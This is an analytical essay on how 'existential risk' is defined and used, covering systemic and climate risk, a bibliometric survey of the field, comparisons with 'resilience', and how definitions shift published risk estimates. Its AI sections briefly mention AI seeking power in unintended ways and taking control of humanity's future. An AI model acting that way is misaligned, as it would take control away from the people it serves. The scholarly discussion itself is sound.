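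They also worry about a false sense of security. A government that pays for faster vaccine production may think it has dealt with pandemics, and do nothing about the public distrust that would keep people from following its advice.

### How the global system adds to the danger

Liu and colleagues list weaknesses but say little about where they come from. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. They treat the world's economies, governments, cultures and infrastructure as one "global system" and describe four ways it contributes to disaster.

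Climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI, unlike asteroids, are hazards that people create by pursuing their own advantage. Seventy-eight fossil fuel producers account for more than 70 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Each of these producers and states benefits from what it does, while the danger falls on everyone.

Connections can also amplify a shock. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Human reactions may make a shock worse. When food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further.

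Vulnerability has grown because the world has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain the first trend with a borrowed thought experiment in which someone leans a hundred ladders against a wall and ties them together. Each ladder is now less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade protects a country from one bad harvest but lets a larger failure spread. The world also relies on a few kinds of grain, and most people would starve without industrial fertilizer and machinery.

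The fourth contribution is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. People have also used up most of the easily reached fossil fuels, which might prevent the survivors of a collapse from industrializing again, although they could at least take metal from the ruins of cities.

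These mechanisms describe well how a disaster could grow, but they do not show how probable one is. The connections that spread large failures also absorb small ones, and Arnscheidt and colleagues only suggest that the trends make global catastrophe more likely and more severe.

They avoid the term "existential risk", though they might seem natural allies for anyone who wants to widen the concept. They explain in a footnote that defining it requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction. They write instead about extinction risk, the risk of global collapse, and global catastrophic risk, using the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide for the last. This lets them study how failures spread without first deciding what makes a future good.

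They recommend speaking of global catastrophic "risk" in the singular, to which many things contribute, instead of listing separate "risks". A list encourages people to study each hazard alone, but the damage may come from several together.

### The ecological case

Climate change is the main example of a danger that grows slowly and causes harm through other dangers. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists have neglected its worst outcomes. They too reject the usual definition of existential risk. They call it "deeply ambiguous" and say it cannot be a solid basis for scientific work until society has discussed which long-term values it refers to.

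Their replacement terms are defined mostly by deaths. "Global decimation risk" is the probability of losing at least 10 percent of the world's population within a given period, and "global catastrophic risk" starts at 25 percent. Both also require critical systems such as food supply to break down. Luke Kemp also co-authored a 2025 paper with Arnscheidt that uses 10 percent as a guideline for "global catastrophic risk", so even a term defined by deaths can be ambiguous.

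Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern about climate change. Changes in climate played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could weaken many countries at once, so that their failures reinforce each other. And it could leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

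In the figures they cite, the chance that the four main maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of production in a given year rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, and with fairly high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion would by 2070.

None of this shows that climate change could end civilization. Kemp and colleagues claim only that it might, and that too few people have studied the possibility. The hottest scenarios also now look less likely. Ord has since explained that humanity has cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and that newer evidence suggests they will raise temperatures less than people had feared. This weakens the argument based on extreme heat more than the argument that fragile societies might collapse at lower temperatures.

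Their term "extinction threat" is especially useful here. It means a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction. Climate change could be one by making some deadlier event much more likely, even if heat alone would never kill everybody.

### Existential for whom?

In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) redefine an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. They distinguish three levels of severity. Threats to survival and to basic needs such as food, water and shelter count as existential, but threats to well-being usually don't.

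Huggel and colleagues' definition covers far more than Bostrom's concept. In the terms of his 2002 grid, it includes terminal losses at every scale, not only for humanity. It also includes some losses that people can endure, since a family whose house floods may find another. Neither permanence nor humanity's potential is part of the definition, so it describes a different concept with the same name.

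There are good reasons to use the word this way. If the sea covers a low-lying island state, the loss may be as total and permanent for that state as an existential catastrophe would be for humanity. Leaders of such states called climate change existential long before Joe Biden did, and in 2022 the UN's climate science panel used the word for the threat to those states. Huggel and colleagues also mention people in the Andes who say their community would no longer exist if the glaciers disappeared.

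Under one proposal, researchers would keep claims about existential risk clear by specifying six things: the process behind the threat, the systems it affects, and its magnitude, probability, timing and scale. The proposal describes scale as a main source of ambiguity. The 2021 floods in Germany, for example, were existential for some small communities but not for the country.

That distinction is easily lost. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) said that, according to the new study, climate change poses an "existential risk" to humanity. The study, by Huggel and colleagues, mainly proposed a definition, and many of its examples concern particular places. R Street Institute's *Climate Change Is—and Is Not—an Existential Risk* uses almost the same definition and says that the risk is existential for some island states, but that there is no evidence that humanity's existence is at stake.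 Kemp and colleagues would reply that researchers have barely looked for such evidence.

### Slow routes to an AI catastrophe

Writers on AI have made similar arguments. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. Its example is set in 2040, when AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve.

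Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describing a catastrophe that needs no final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. If AI does that work, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose all influence without any AI system plotting to take it. They might end up unable to afford food, or stay rich but have no say in what happens. The second outcome is an existential catastrophe only under a definition that includes lost potential, so counting it requires a broad view of outcomes as well as causes.

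Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or privacy may organize, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make the companies harder to stop. Their argument explains how resistance might fail but gives no reason to think it probably would.

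The same objection applies to climate scenarios, because people can respond to a bad harvest by planting a different crop. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that models of deaths from climate change rarely include adaptation.

### Is everything that weakens society an existential risk?

Liu and colleagues have trouble meeting Sartori's demand that even a very general concept exclude something. Their examples of vulnerabilities include ageing, greeting customs that involve physical contact, and the public's habit of laughing at disaster scenarios. They hope that their typology will raise mundane political and economic matters "to the plane of existential risks" and so draw attention to them. But if nearly every social problem is existential, the word no longer helps anyone decide which problem to work on.

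In *The Precipice*, Ord offers a way to study these problems without calling all of them existential risks. The online entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites his book, defines a risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A "security factor" reduces that probability. Distrust of governments can then be called a risk factor without claiming that distrust might end the world.

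This still includes a great deal, because a factor may raise the probability by only one in a billion. Sometimes it is even unclear whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. Ord mentions global economic stagnation as a likely risk factor, but stagnation might also delay dangerous technologies. So a claim about a risk factor needs an estimate of the size of its effect. A comment on the forum post *climate change problem profile* quotes a guess by the careers organization 80,000 Hours that climate change contributes at most about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks. The figure is rough, but it is specific enough for others to dispute.

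Some people doubt that risks and risk factors are really distinct. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if Y makes X more likely, then X also makes Y more likely, so probability theory treats the two alike. This doesn't make causes and effects interchangeable. A falling barometer and a storm each make the other more likely, but smashing the barometer won't prevent the storm. The post's better argument is that climate change could be a risk factor for something worse, and could also ruin civilization directly by making the whole Earth unable to support complex societies. The same thing can therefore be both a risk and a risk factor.

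*Existential Risk is a single category* describes a harder case, in which nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilization, which leads an extremist group to end the world with an engineered virus. The post argues that whether this was a nuclear or a biological catastrophe is neither well defined nor important, because existential risk is the probability of certain outcomes, whatever causes them. On this view, the important question is how much each factor adds to the total risk.

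This seems right, and half of Ord's distinction still holds. An existential catastrophe is an outcome, and a risk factor is something that makes that outcome more likely, however many causes are involved. But this doesn't justify listing nuclear war as an "existential risk" and climate change separately as a "factor". ÓhÉigeartaigh found that even a large nuclear war would probably not kill everyone directly. Like climate change, it would have to act through hunger, collapse and a failure to recover.

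Kasirzadeh also quotes Ord as saying that he takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that add up to something bad. Slow damage can still fit this description if the decisive event is the moment when recovery becomes impossible, which might pass unnoticed. Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that his central concern about climate change is what our actions now might lead to later, not that humanity would end this century.

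Gradual disempowerment fits the distinction between risk factors and catastrophes less well. People lose a little influence every year, and this loss starts as a risk factor and eventually becomes the catastrophe, though no single year has to be decisive.

### One chain from a failed harvest

The following invented chain shows how the different uses of the term apply to a single disaster.

1. Heat and drought ruin the maize harvest in several of the main growing regions in the same year.
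2. Exporting countries keep their grain, prices soar, and people in importing countries go hungry.
3. A fragile government falls, and the fighting draws in two neighbours with nuclear weapons.
4. The neighbours use them. Smoke darkens the sky, harvests fail around the world, and industrial civilization collapses, with billions dead.
5. The survivors have a damaged climate and little coal or oil within reach, and they never rebuild.

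| View | Which link it would call the risk | What it would call the failed harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | None, unless the survivors die out | A possible contributor |
| Bostrom and Ord | Link 5, where the loss becomes permanent | A risk factor, in Ord's terms |
| Liu and colleagues | No single link, since the risk comes from the whole combination | A hazard that meets a vulnerable food system |
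| Arnscheidt and colleagues | Link 4, when about a tenth of humanity has died | A hazard that export bans amplify |
| Kemp and colleagues | Link 4, when a quarter has died | Part of what makes climate change a "global catastrophic threat" |
| Huggel and colleagues | Link 2 for people who cannot get food, and link 3 for the state that falls | The start of an existential risk to those people |

The evidence for the links is uneven. Researchers have modelled maize losses and seen export bans raise prices, but the link from hunger to war is much less certain. Kemp and colleagues describe the relationship between climate and conflict as complicated, and say the danger is clearest in places that already have ethnic conflict. It is also unclear whether survivors could recover from a global collapse.

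Suppose, for illustration, that such a harvest failure has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, that the war has a 20 percent chance of causing a global collapse, and that the collapse has a 20 percent chance of being permanent. The chance that the harvest failure leads to permanent collapse is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the result, and this is the sound part of Liu and colleagues' multiplication.

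The example also shows why it is hard to attribute the risk to one cause. If this is the only route to catastrophe, preventing any one of the harvest failure, the war, the collapse or the failure to rebuild would remove the entire 0.2 percent. Attributing the full 0.2 percent to each of the four and adding them up would give 0.8 percent, four times the actual risk.

People who study systemic risk could argue that even a 0.2 percent chance justifies serious attention to harvests, because there are many such routes. Fifty independent routes, each with that probability, would together give a risk of about 9.5 percent. But nobody has counted the routes, and they are unlikely to be independent, because many would pass through the same few links. If most of them ran through nuclear war, preventing that war would close most of them, and the older habit of concentrating on a few great hazards would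 be more useful than its critics admit. If they had little in common except a fragile food system, it would make more sense to start by protecting that system.

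## Do the disciplines that use the term work together?

Tracing how a failed harvest could lead to permanent collapse takes knowledge of crops, trade, war and the way societies rebuild, and no one discipline covers all of these. One hope is that a broad concept of existential risk gives specialists in these fields a reason to read each other's work. If it does, they should cite work from each other's fields.

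Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic study of this kind in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that contained "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 documents, discarded about two thirds of them, and grouped the remaining 1,105 into ten clusters.

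### How to sort 3,437 documents

Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works. Nobody has to sort the documents by discipline beforehand. A philosopher's paper and a climate scientist's paper count as similar if their reference lists overlap enough, even if the two researchers have never heard of each other.

The method gives less weight to widely cited works. Suppose 200 of the documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper. Two documents that share this reference gain a link of 1/200. If they are also the only two that cite some study of wheat yields after volcanic eruptions, that reference adds 1/2, a hundred times as much. Two papers that share only the reference for the standard definition are therefore barely linked.

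A computer program then grouped the documents into clusters with strong links inside them, and Jehn and colleagues removed material in several steps:

1. They dropped documents with no references in common with the main group, which were roughly half of the total. They also dropped documents that shared only a single reference with the others, and clusters of five documents or fewer.
2. All nine authors looked through the titles and abstracts in the remaining clusters. They threw out eight clusters that most of them considered irrelevant to global catastrophic or existential risk.
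3. On a closer reading, they threw out three more small clusters with hardly any relevant documents.

The second step provides direct evidence that "existential risk" is ambiguous. Some of the discarded documents used the phrase for the danger that an illness poses to a patient. These documents formed a whole cluster, whose authors cite the same works and use the phrase in their own way, so the usage is more than a slip in one paper. Jehn and colleagues also found people using the phrase for threats to a single industry. "Global catastrophic risk", by contrast, nearly always had its original meaning.

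The first step removed some documents that clearly belong to the field, so the authors searched the rejected documents by hand to find them. These included Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* and Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, two of the most thorough critiques of the field. OpenAlex sometimes has incorrect or missing reference lists, so a document may have seemed unconnected only because the catalogue had no record of what it cited. The removal of these critiques therefore doesn't necessarily mean that critics and insiders read different books.

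### Ten clusters

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these only mention the terms in passing, but a separate collection that researchers checked by hand shows a similar trend. Most early documents were philosophical or concerned governance, and the range of subjects widened later.

| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, duties to future generations, the difficulty of estimating rare disasters |
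| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control over AI, arms races, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Paths from warming to global catastrophe, security, the dangers of cooling the planet artificially |
| Governance | Models of global governance, international law, artificial cooling again |
| Pandemics | Lessons from COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks, diseases that pass from animals to people |
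| Transhumanism | Whether making people biologically more moral would reduce the risk |
| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people if something blocks the sun or destroys electricity grids |
| Risk management and mitigation | Hazards that interact, fragile supply chains, crisis planning |
| Reasoning and risk | Mental biases, unpredictable events, the influence of science fiction |
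| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

Every cluster shares at least some references with the others, though sometimes very few. The largest overlaps are between the Foundations cluster and the clusters on artificial intelligence and climate change. The climate cluster is linked most evenly to all the others, and Jehn and colleagues think it may connect ideas about global catastrophe with more general research on risk.

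Most of the smaller clusters overlap more with some other cluster than with Foundations. The exception is food security, whose authors started from the foundational works and whose references now also appear in the Foundations cluster. This is the best evidence in the study that ideas moved in both directions. But a small group of authors wrote most of the food research, so the exchange may be due more to a few determined people than to the concept of existential risk.

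Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as human-made climate change. Jehn and colleagues explain that nuclear war research was a separate field long before anyone coined "existential risk", and that most of its researchers never adopted the term. Research on asteroids and ecological collapse is missing too. An earlier study of the United Nations digital library found that 69 percent of the library's mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. In the research literature, about a quarter of each year's publications are on AI.

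This gap is serious because the concept is supposed to bring disciplines together. The broad definition clearly covers a nuclear war that permanently ends civilization, but a definition can cover a subject without drawing in the people who study it. The term spread most easily in areas such as advanced AI, where no older community had its own vocabulary.

### What shared references can and cannot show

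Shared references are weak evidence that disciplines work together, since two people who cite the same ten books may never have read each other's papers. Joint papers by people from different departments would be better evidence, and a case where a result from one field changed a calculation in another would be better still.

Many documents also mention the term without using the concept. Most studies in the pandemics cluster call a pandemic an existential risk only to mean that it is very dangerous. Only two documents in the climate cluster address what would count as an existential risk from climate change, and their answers have little in common. Huggel and colleagues base their definition on survival and basic needs. The other document uses temperature alone, classifying warming above 3°C as catastrophic and warming above 5°C as beyond catastrophic.

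The clusters are also coherent partly because Jehn and colleagues, who all had experience in the field, removed whatever did not fit their own understanding of it. That was reasonable for a survey of the field, but it means the final map cannot show how well everyone who uses the term "existential risk" works together.

In other ways the study may underestimate cooperation. It misses relevant work that never mentions either term, including a paper by Jehn himself on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. A group at the University of Helsinki studies global food shocks much like those in the food security cluster, but does not describe them as catastrophic risks. Researchers on advanced AI often publish on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which scholarly catalogues do not cover. All these researchers may be cooperating in ways that the study's data do not show.

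Publishing patterns are stronger evidence that the disciplines work separately. The field has no journal of its own. *Futures* is a leading outlet only for the Foundations cluster, while *AI & Society* serves the clusters on AI and on reasoning. Most of the conferences take place in Britain or the United States, where authors contribute about 60 percent of the publications. An agronomist in Brazil would have few places to meet an AI researcher with similar worries.

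Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is firmly established but still partly isolated. They recommend new conferences, workshops that bring clusters together, and shared methods, so that AI researchers could, for instance, borrow ways of assessing risk from climate science. They also want scholars to call the field "global catastrophic risk" and keep "existential risk" for a special case, mainly because this would make the research easier to find. Two of them, Arnscheidt and Kemp, had already objected to defining "existential risk" by the value of the future, so the recommendation is not independent of that earlier objection. The argument about finding research is still sound, since anyone can repeat the search and check the results.

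### Cooperation without agreement

People can work together despite ambiguity. The best-known argument for this is in Star and Griesemer's (1989) study of a natural history museum, *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist with a sugar and shipping fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to find out how the environment shapes evolution, so he needed thousands of animals with exact records of where they had lived.

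The people who supplied them had other aims. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping trips and wanted to preserve California's wildlife, trappers and farmers wanted money, and the university wanted to serve the state. They worked together without ever agreeing on what the museum was for, and Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation", in science or in any other kind of work.

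They explained the museum's success partly by what they called boundary objects. A boundary object is something that several groups use for different purposes. It is loose enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. California was one. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but the outline of the state was the same on both. Another was the idea of a species, which matches no individual animal exactly and was useful to everyone because it was "fairly vague".

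"Existential risk" could work in the same way. An AI researcher might use it to mean extinction, a philosopher the loss of most future value, and a climate scientist the collapse of civilization. Each could use the term precisely with colleagues in their own field and more loosely when applying for a grant with the other two.

The other half of the explanation is that Grinnell made everybody follow the same procedure. Collectors had to preserve each animal in a set way and record its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. They could do this without knowing any evolutionary theory, and a biologist who had never met them could use the result. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that people who borrowed the idea of a boundary object had mostly taken up its flexibility. She stressed that a boundary object also depends on how the work is organized, and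 on people moving back and forth between the loose shared version and the exact local ones.

### The same dispute over "resilience"

Environmental researchers have had the same argument about the word "resilience". In ecology, it first referred to how much disturbance a system can absorb while keeping the same basic relationships. It then spread to planning, economics and development aid. In 2007, Brand and Jax counted ten categories of meaning in an article reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*. They argued that the looseness was "highly valuable" because it helped disciplines talk to one another and to practitioners. They proposed that ecologists keep an exact, descriptive concept under a name such as "ecosystem resilience", and that everyone remain free to use the loose one when talking with other fields.

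*Is conceptual vagueness an asset?* (Strunz 2011), a working paper that became an article in *Ecological Economics* the next year, set out the arguments on both sides. Strunz called a term vague if its several meanings overlap so much that people can hardly separate them. He set aside ambiguous terms, whose meanings have little or nothing in common, and so ignored the "resilience" that psychologists study in children.

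He found three arguments for precision. Precise definitions make a researcher's value judgments explicit, as the sociologist Max Weber wanted. They also show where a concept stops applying. And they make claims testable because, as Karl Popper argued, a precise claim rules out more possible outcomes.

There were three arguments on the other side. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that creative work thrives on open language. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a few examples explain the word "game" better than any definition, and words like it are easy to extend to new cases. Finally, when the stakes are high and the facts uncertain, scientists have to work with people outside science to solve problems, and insisting on exact theory may hinder them.

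Strunz concluded that how precise a concept should be depends on the task. A database of the thresholds at which ecosystems suddenly change needs exact concepts, while advice to land managers may not. He also doubted that precision does much harm to communication. The obstacle to understanding may be people who insist that their own definition is the only proper one. Researchers who accept other meanings as equally legitimate can be precise and still understand each other. If he is right, the case for leaving "existential risk" loose is weaker than it looks, because three exact definitions with different names would serve the philosopher, the climate scientist and the AI researcher just as well.

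Baggio, Brown and Hellebrandt (2015), in *Boundary object or bridging concept?*, checked whether "resilience" had connected the fields that use it. They traced the citations among 994 papers that had the word in the title and had been cited at least ten times. This test is stricter than the one Jehn and colleagues used, because a direct citation suggests that one author at least knows of another's work.

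| Field | Average share of links to papers in the same field |
|---|---|
| Psychology | 72% |
| Ecology and environmental sciences | 68% |
| Social sciences | 51% |
| Engineering | 39% |
| Social-ecological systems | 14% |

Baggio and colleagues called resilience a boundary object in a limited sense and only a weak bridge between fields. A few papers accounted for most of the citations between fields. The exception was research on social-ecological systems, which studies people and their environment together. It drew on work from several disciplines, though about half of its links were to ecology. Some of the separation is unsurprising, since a psychologist who studies how children cope with hardship has little reason to cite an engineer. The study included only papers with at least ten citations, which favoured older work, so it may have missed newer links between fields.

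### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

"Resilience" and "existential risk" both spread quickly, took on different meanings in different fields, and connected those fields less than their popularity would suggest. Both also mix description with approval or alarm. Strunz proposed keeping "resilience" descriptive and using "sustainability" to express the goal, much as Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of good societies. Some of the intended partners have also kept their distance from each term. Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015), in *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, describe a "troubled dialogue" from which social scientists may feel detached, and some climate researchers similarly avoid "existential risk".

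Resilience, however, began as a descriptive idea in ecology, so ecologists who disliked the later uses had an exact meaning to return to. Bostrom's concept of existential risk was broad and depended on values from the start. Its only descriptive core is extinction, which leaves out much of what Bostrom meant it to cover.

The disciplines also differ in what they can test. A hydrologist can measure how far the groundwater under a field is from the level at which salt ruins the soil, and economists have used that distance to measure resilience. Nobody can observe that a collapse is permanent. A more exact definition of existential catastrophe would help people argue about it, but it would not make the central claim testable in Popper's sense. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as how much smoke a burning city produces.

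The comparison with the museum also fails for a more basic reason. Everyone there agreed on the outline of California and filled it in differently, while users of "existential risk" disagree about what the term covers. A flood that destroys a village fits the definition by Huggel and colleagues but falls far outside Bostrom's. Users of the term also lack an equivalent of Grinnell's notebook. Jehn and colleagues mention that there are no standard frameworks for assessing these risks, which makes it hard for governments to compare them.

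Some narrower terms seem better suited to collaboration between disciplines. Researchers on food security coined "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" for any event that fills the sky with particles and cools the Earth, such as a huge eruption or a nuclear war. A volcanologist can estimate the particles, a climate modeller the temperature and an agronomist the harvest, each passing the result to the next. A newer term, "global catastrophic food failure", means a worldwide food shortfall of 5 percent or more over a period of years. These terms keep one advantage of a broad concept, because each covers several causes, but specialists can use them without settling what humanity's potential is. Jehn and colleagues want researchers to coin more of them.

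### A field or a way of looking at things?

People in the field have worried for some time about what it should cover. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced a 2018 special issue of *Futures* with papers on supervolcanoes, chemical weapons, criminal trials after disasters and urban planning in South Korea. They saw experts on single hazards as a "vital resource" and wanted much stronger connections with them. They also admitted that it may be hard to set strict limits on what the field studies.

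They suggested that existential risk could be both a field and a framework for examining other subjects. Someone who studies geoengineering, for example, could ask whether it makes a global catastrophe more or less likely. The idea is modest and attractive because researchers can stay in their own discipline and add one question. But it offers little help to a journal editor or funder who has to decide what counts as work on existential risk, because almost any technology or institution has some influence on the chance of catastrophe.

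Four years later, *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) described the field as "interdisciplinary and idiosyncratic" and at a crossroads. Its questions included how to choose which risks to work on, whether the field can have a coherent scientific approach, and how diverse it is. The article deliberately gave no definitive answers. After twenty years of existential risk studies, it still called the field's subject "extreme technological risks", a phrase that on its face leaves out asteroids and natural pandemics.

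Institutions can keep researchers working together even when a definition of existential risk does not. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, but other university centres are growing. According to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), only a handful of centres work on several existential risks at once, and concentrating on one is more common. Two of the centres with a broad scope are Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, and the newer Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Both employ physicists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and social scientists.

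Their directors defend the breadth on practical grounds. S. M. Amadae of the Cambridge centre argues that the same preparations can help with several kinds of disaster. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Chicago laboratory, says that worries about AI are generally about AI combined with something else, such as nuclear command systems or cyberattacks. Both arguments support studying many causes together, but neither requires a broad view of outcomes, since a centre that counted only deaths could make the same arguments.

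Holz's ultimate goal is a new discipline for existential threats. For now, the Chicago laboratory offers an undergraduate course called "Are we doomed?" and a ten-week summer fellowship, which more than 100 students have taken since 2022. Cambridge went further and started a one-year master's degree in 2025. Its first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. Cambridge's centre has "existential risk" in its own name, but it called the degree "global risk and resilience".

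A common course of study might give people from different disciplines a shared set of methods, which is what the field lacks most. It is too early to know whether it will, since the first class was due to graduate in July 2026 and the Cambridge centre plans to admit its first PhD students in the autumn of 2027. Many of the master's students were heading for finance, the civil service and think tanks, where any cooperation between disciplines would not appear in a citation database.

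## How much do risk estimates depend on the definition?

Researchers from different disciplines can compare their conclusions about existential risk by giving probabilities, but only if those probabilities refer to the same outcome, and often they don't. Suppose a forecaster sorts all the ways the future could go into five groups.

| Outcome | Probability | "Existential risk" if the term covers this row and every row above it |
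|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | 1% | 1% |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | 2% | 3% |
| People survive under a permanent tyranny, or lose control of their future for good | 5% | 8% |
| People survive and stay free, but the future achieves less than half of its potential | 40% | 48% |
| Everything else | 52% | – |

This forecaster could put "the existential risk" at 1, 3, 8 or 48 percent, depending on the definition, without changing any of their beliefs. The increase from 8 to 48 percent is the largest and the least secure, because much of the added 40 percentage points would no longer count if the threshold α were stricter than half.

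### Three famous numbers

Published figures have the same problem. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, lists three together as examples of alarming estimates. Ord's one in six is for existential catastrophe of any kind, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 percent is for a collapse of civilization, and the median of 19 percent from a 2008 conference in Oxford is for extinction.

Rees's estimate of 50 percent and Ord's of about one in six are compatible. Someone could accept both by giving collapse a 50 percent chance, expecting one collapse in three to be permanent, and considering the risk from other catastrophes negligible.

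ÓhÉigeartaigh called Ord's figure similar to the conference's, but those two do conflict. The conference's figure for extinction is higher than Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, and extinction can't be likelier than a category that includes it. Ord's period is also about twenty years longer, which should make his figure higher. His estimate for extinction alone must be below one in six, so comparing estimates for extinction alone widens the gap.

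Mixing up the definitions does more harm once someone puts the number into a calculation. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* assumes that every century is worth the same amount v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The chance of getting through i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and adding up all the future centuries gives an expected value of

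v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries like this one. The paper uses such models to argue that a high risk can make reducing it now less valuable, because people who survived this century would probably not last much longer.

The invented forecaster's percentages, applied to every century, make the future worth 99 centuries if r covers only extinction, about 32 if it also includes permanent collapse, 11.5 if it adds tyranny and loss of control, and barely one if it adds the disappointing futures. The last result is absurd, because the model treats a free society with 40 percent of its potential as worthless. The paper states that the model counts only extinction, but two of the three figures it quotes include outcomes that people would survive.

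### A tournament with countable outcomes

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 percent of humans died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Despite the tournament's name, neither definition covers a permanent tyranny in which few people die.

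According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent.

Part of the twentyfold gap between the experts' 20 percent estimate for catastrophe and the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate for extinction comes from comparing different outcomes. The experts' estimate is 2.2 times the superforecasters' when both groups estimate catastrophe, and 6 times when both estimate extinction. The change of outcome therefore accounts for a factor of 9 using the superforecasters' answers, or 3.3 using the experts'. The rest is disagreement between people who were given the same definition.

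The definition also changes which danger ranks highest. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates.

| Cause | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
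| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill almost everyone. Which of the two a government should worry about more, on these estimates, depends on which threshold it uses. The estimate for natural pathogens falls the most between the two thresholds, by a factor of more than 500, because forecasters could imagine a terrible natural pandemic much more easily than one with almost no survivors.

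Hadshar warns that the columns aren't directly comparable, because Ord's definition is broader and his period longer. We can still roughly estimate how much of the gap the definition could explain. For engineered pathogens, Ord's figure is 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. But a pathogen that destroyed most of humanity's potential would almost certainly kill more than a tenth of humanity first. A superforecaster who gave that many deaths a 0.8 percent chance could hardly give existential catastrophe from the same cause a higher one. Ord's estimate is four times that 0.8 percent, so the wider definition can explain a factor of about 80 at most. Twenty extra years can't explain the remaining factor of four unless the danger rises very steeply at the end.

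The same test doesn't work for AI, where Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. AI could take control of humanity's future without killing a tenth of humanity, so the 2.13 percent isn't an upper bound on the superforecasters' estimate of existential risk. They weren't asked about such a takeover, and they may have thought it very unlikely or agreed with Ord about it.

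Hadshar's comparison table also lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14 percent next to the forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity. According to a footnote, Carlsmith's figure is the probability that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in unintended ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. A disaster could do that much damage without killing anyone. Hadshar gives the different definitions in footnotes, so a reader who copies only the table will lose them.

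### When the outcome stays the same

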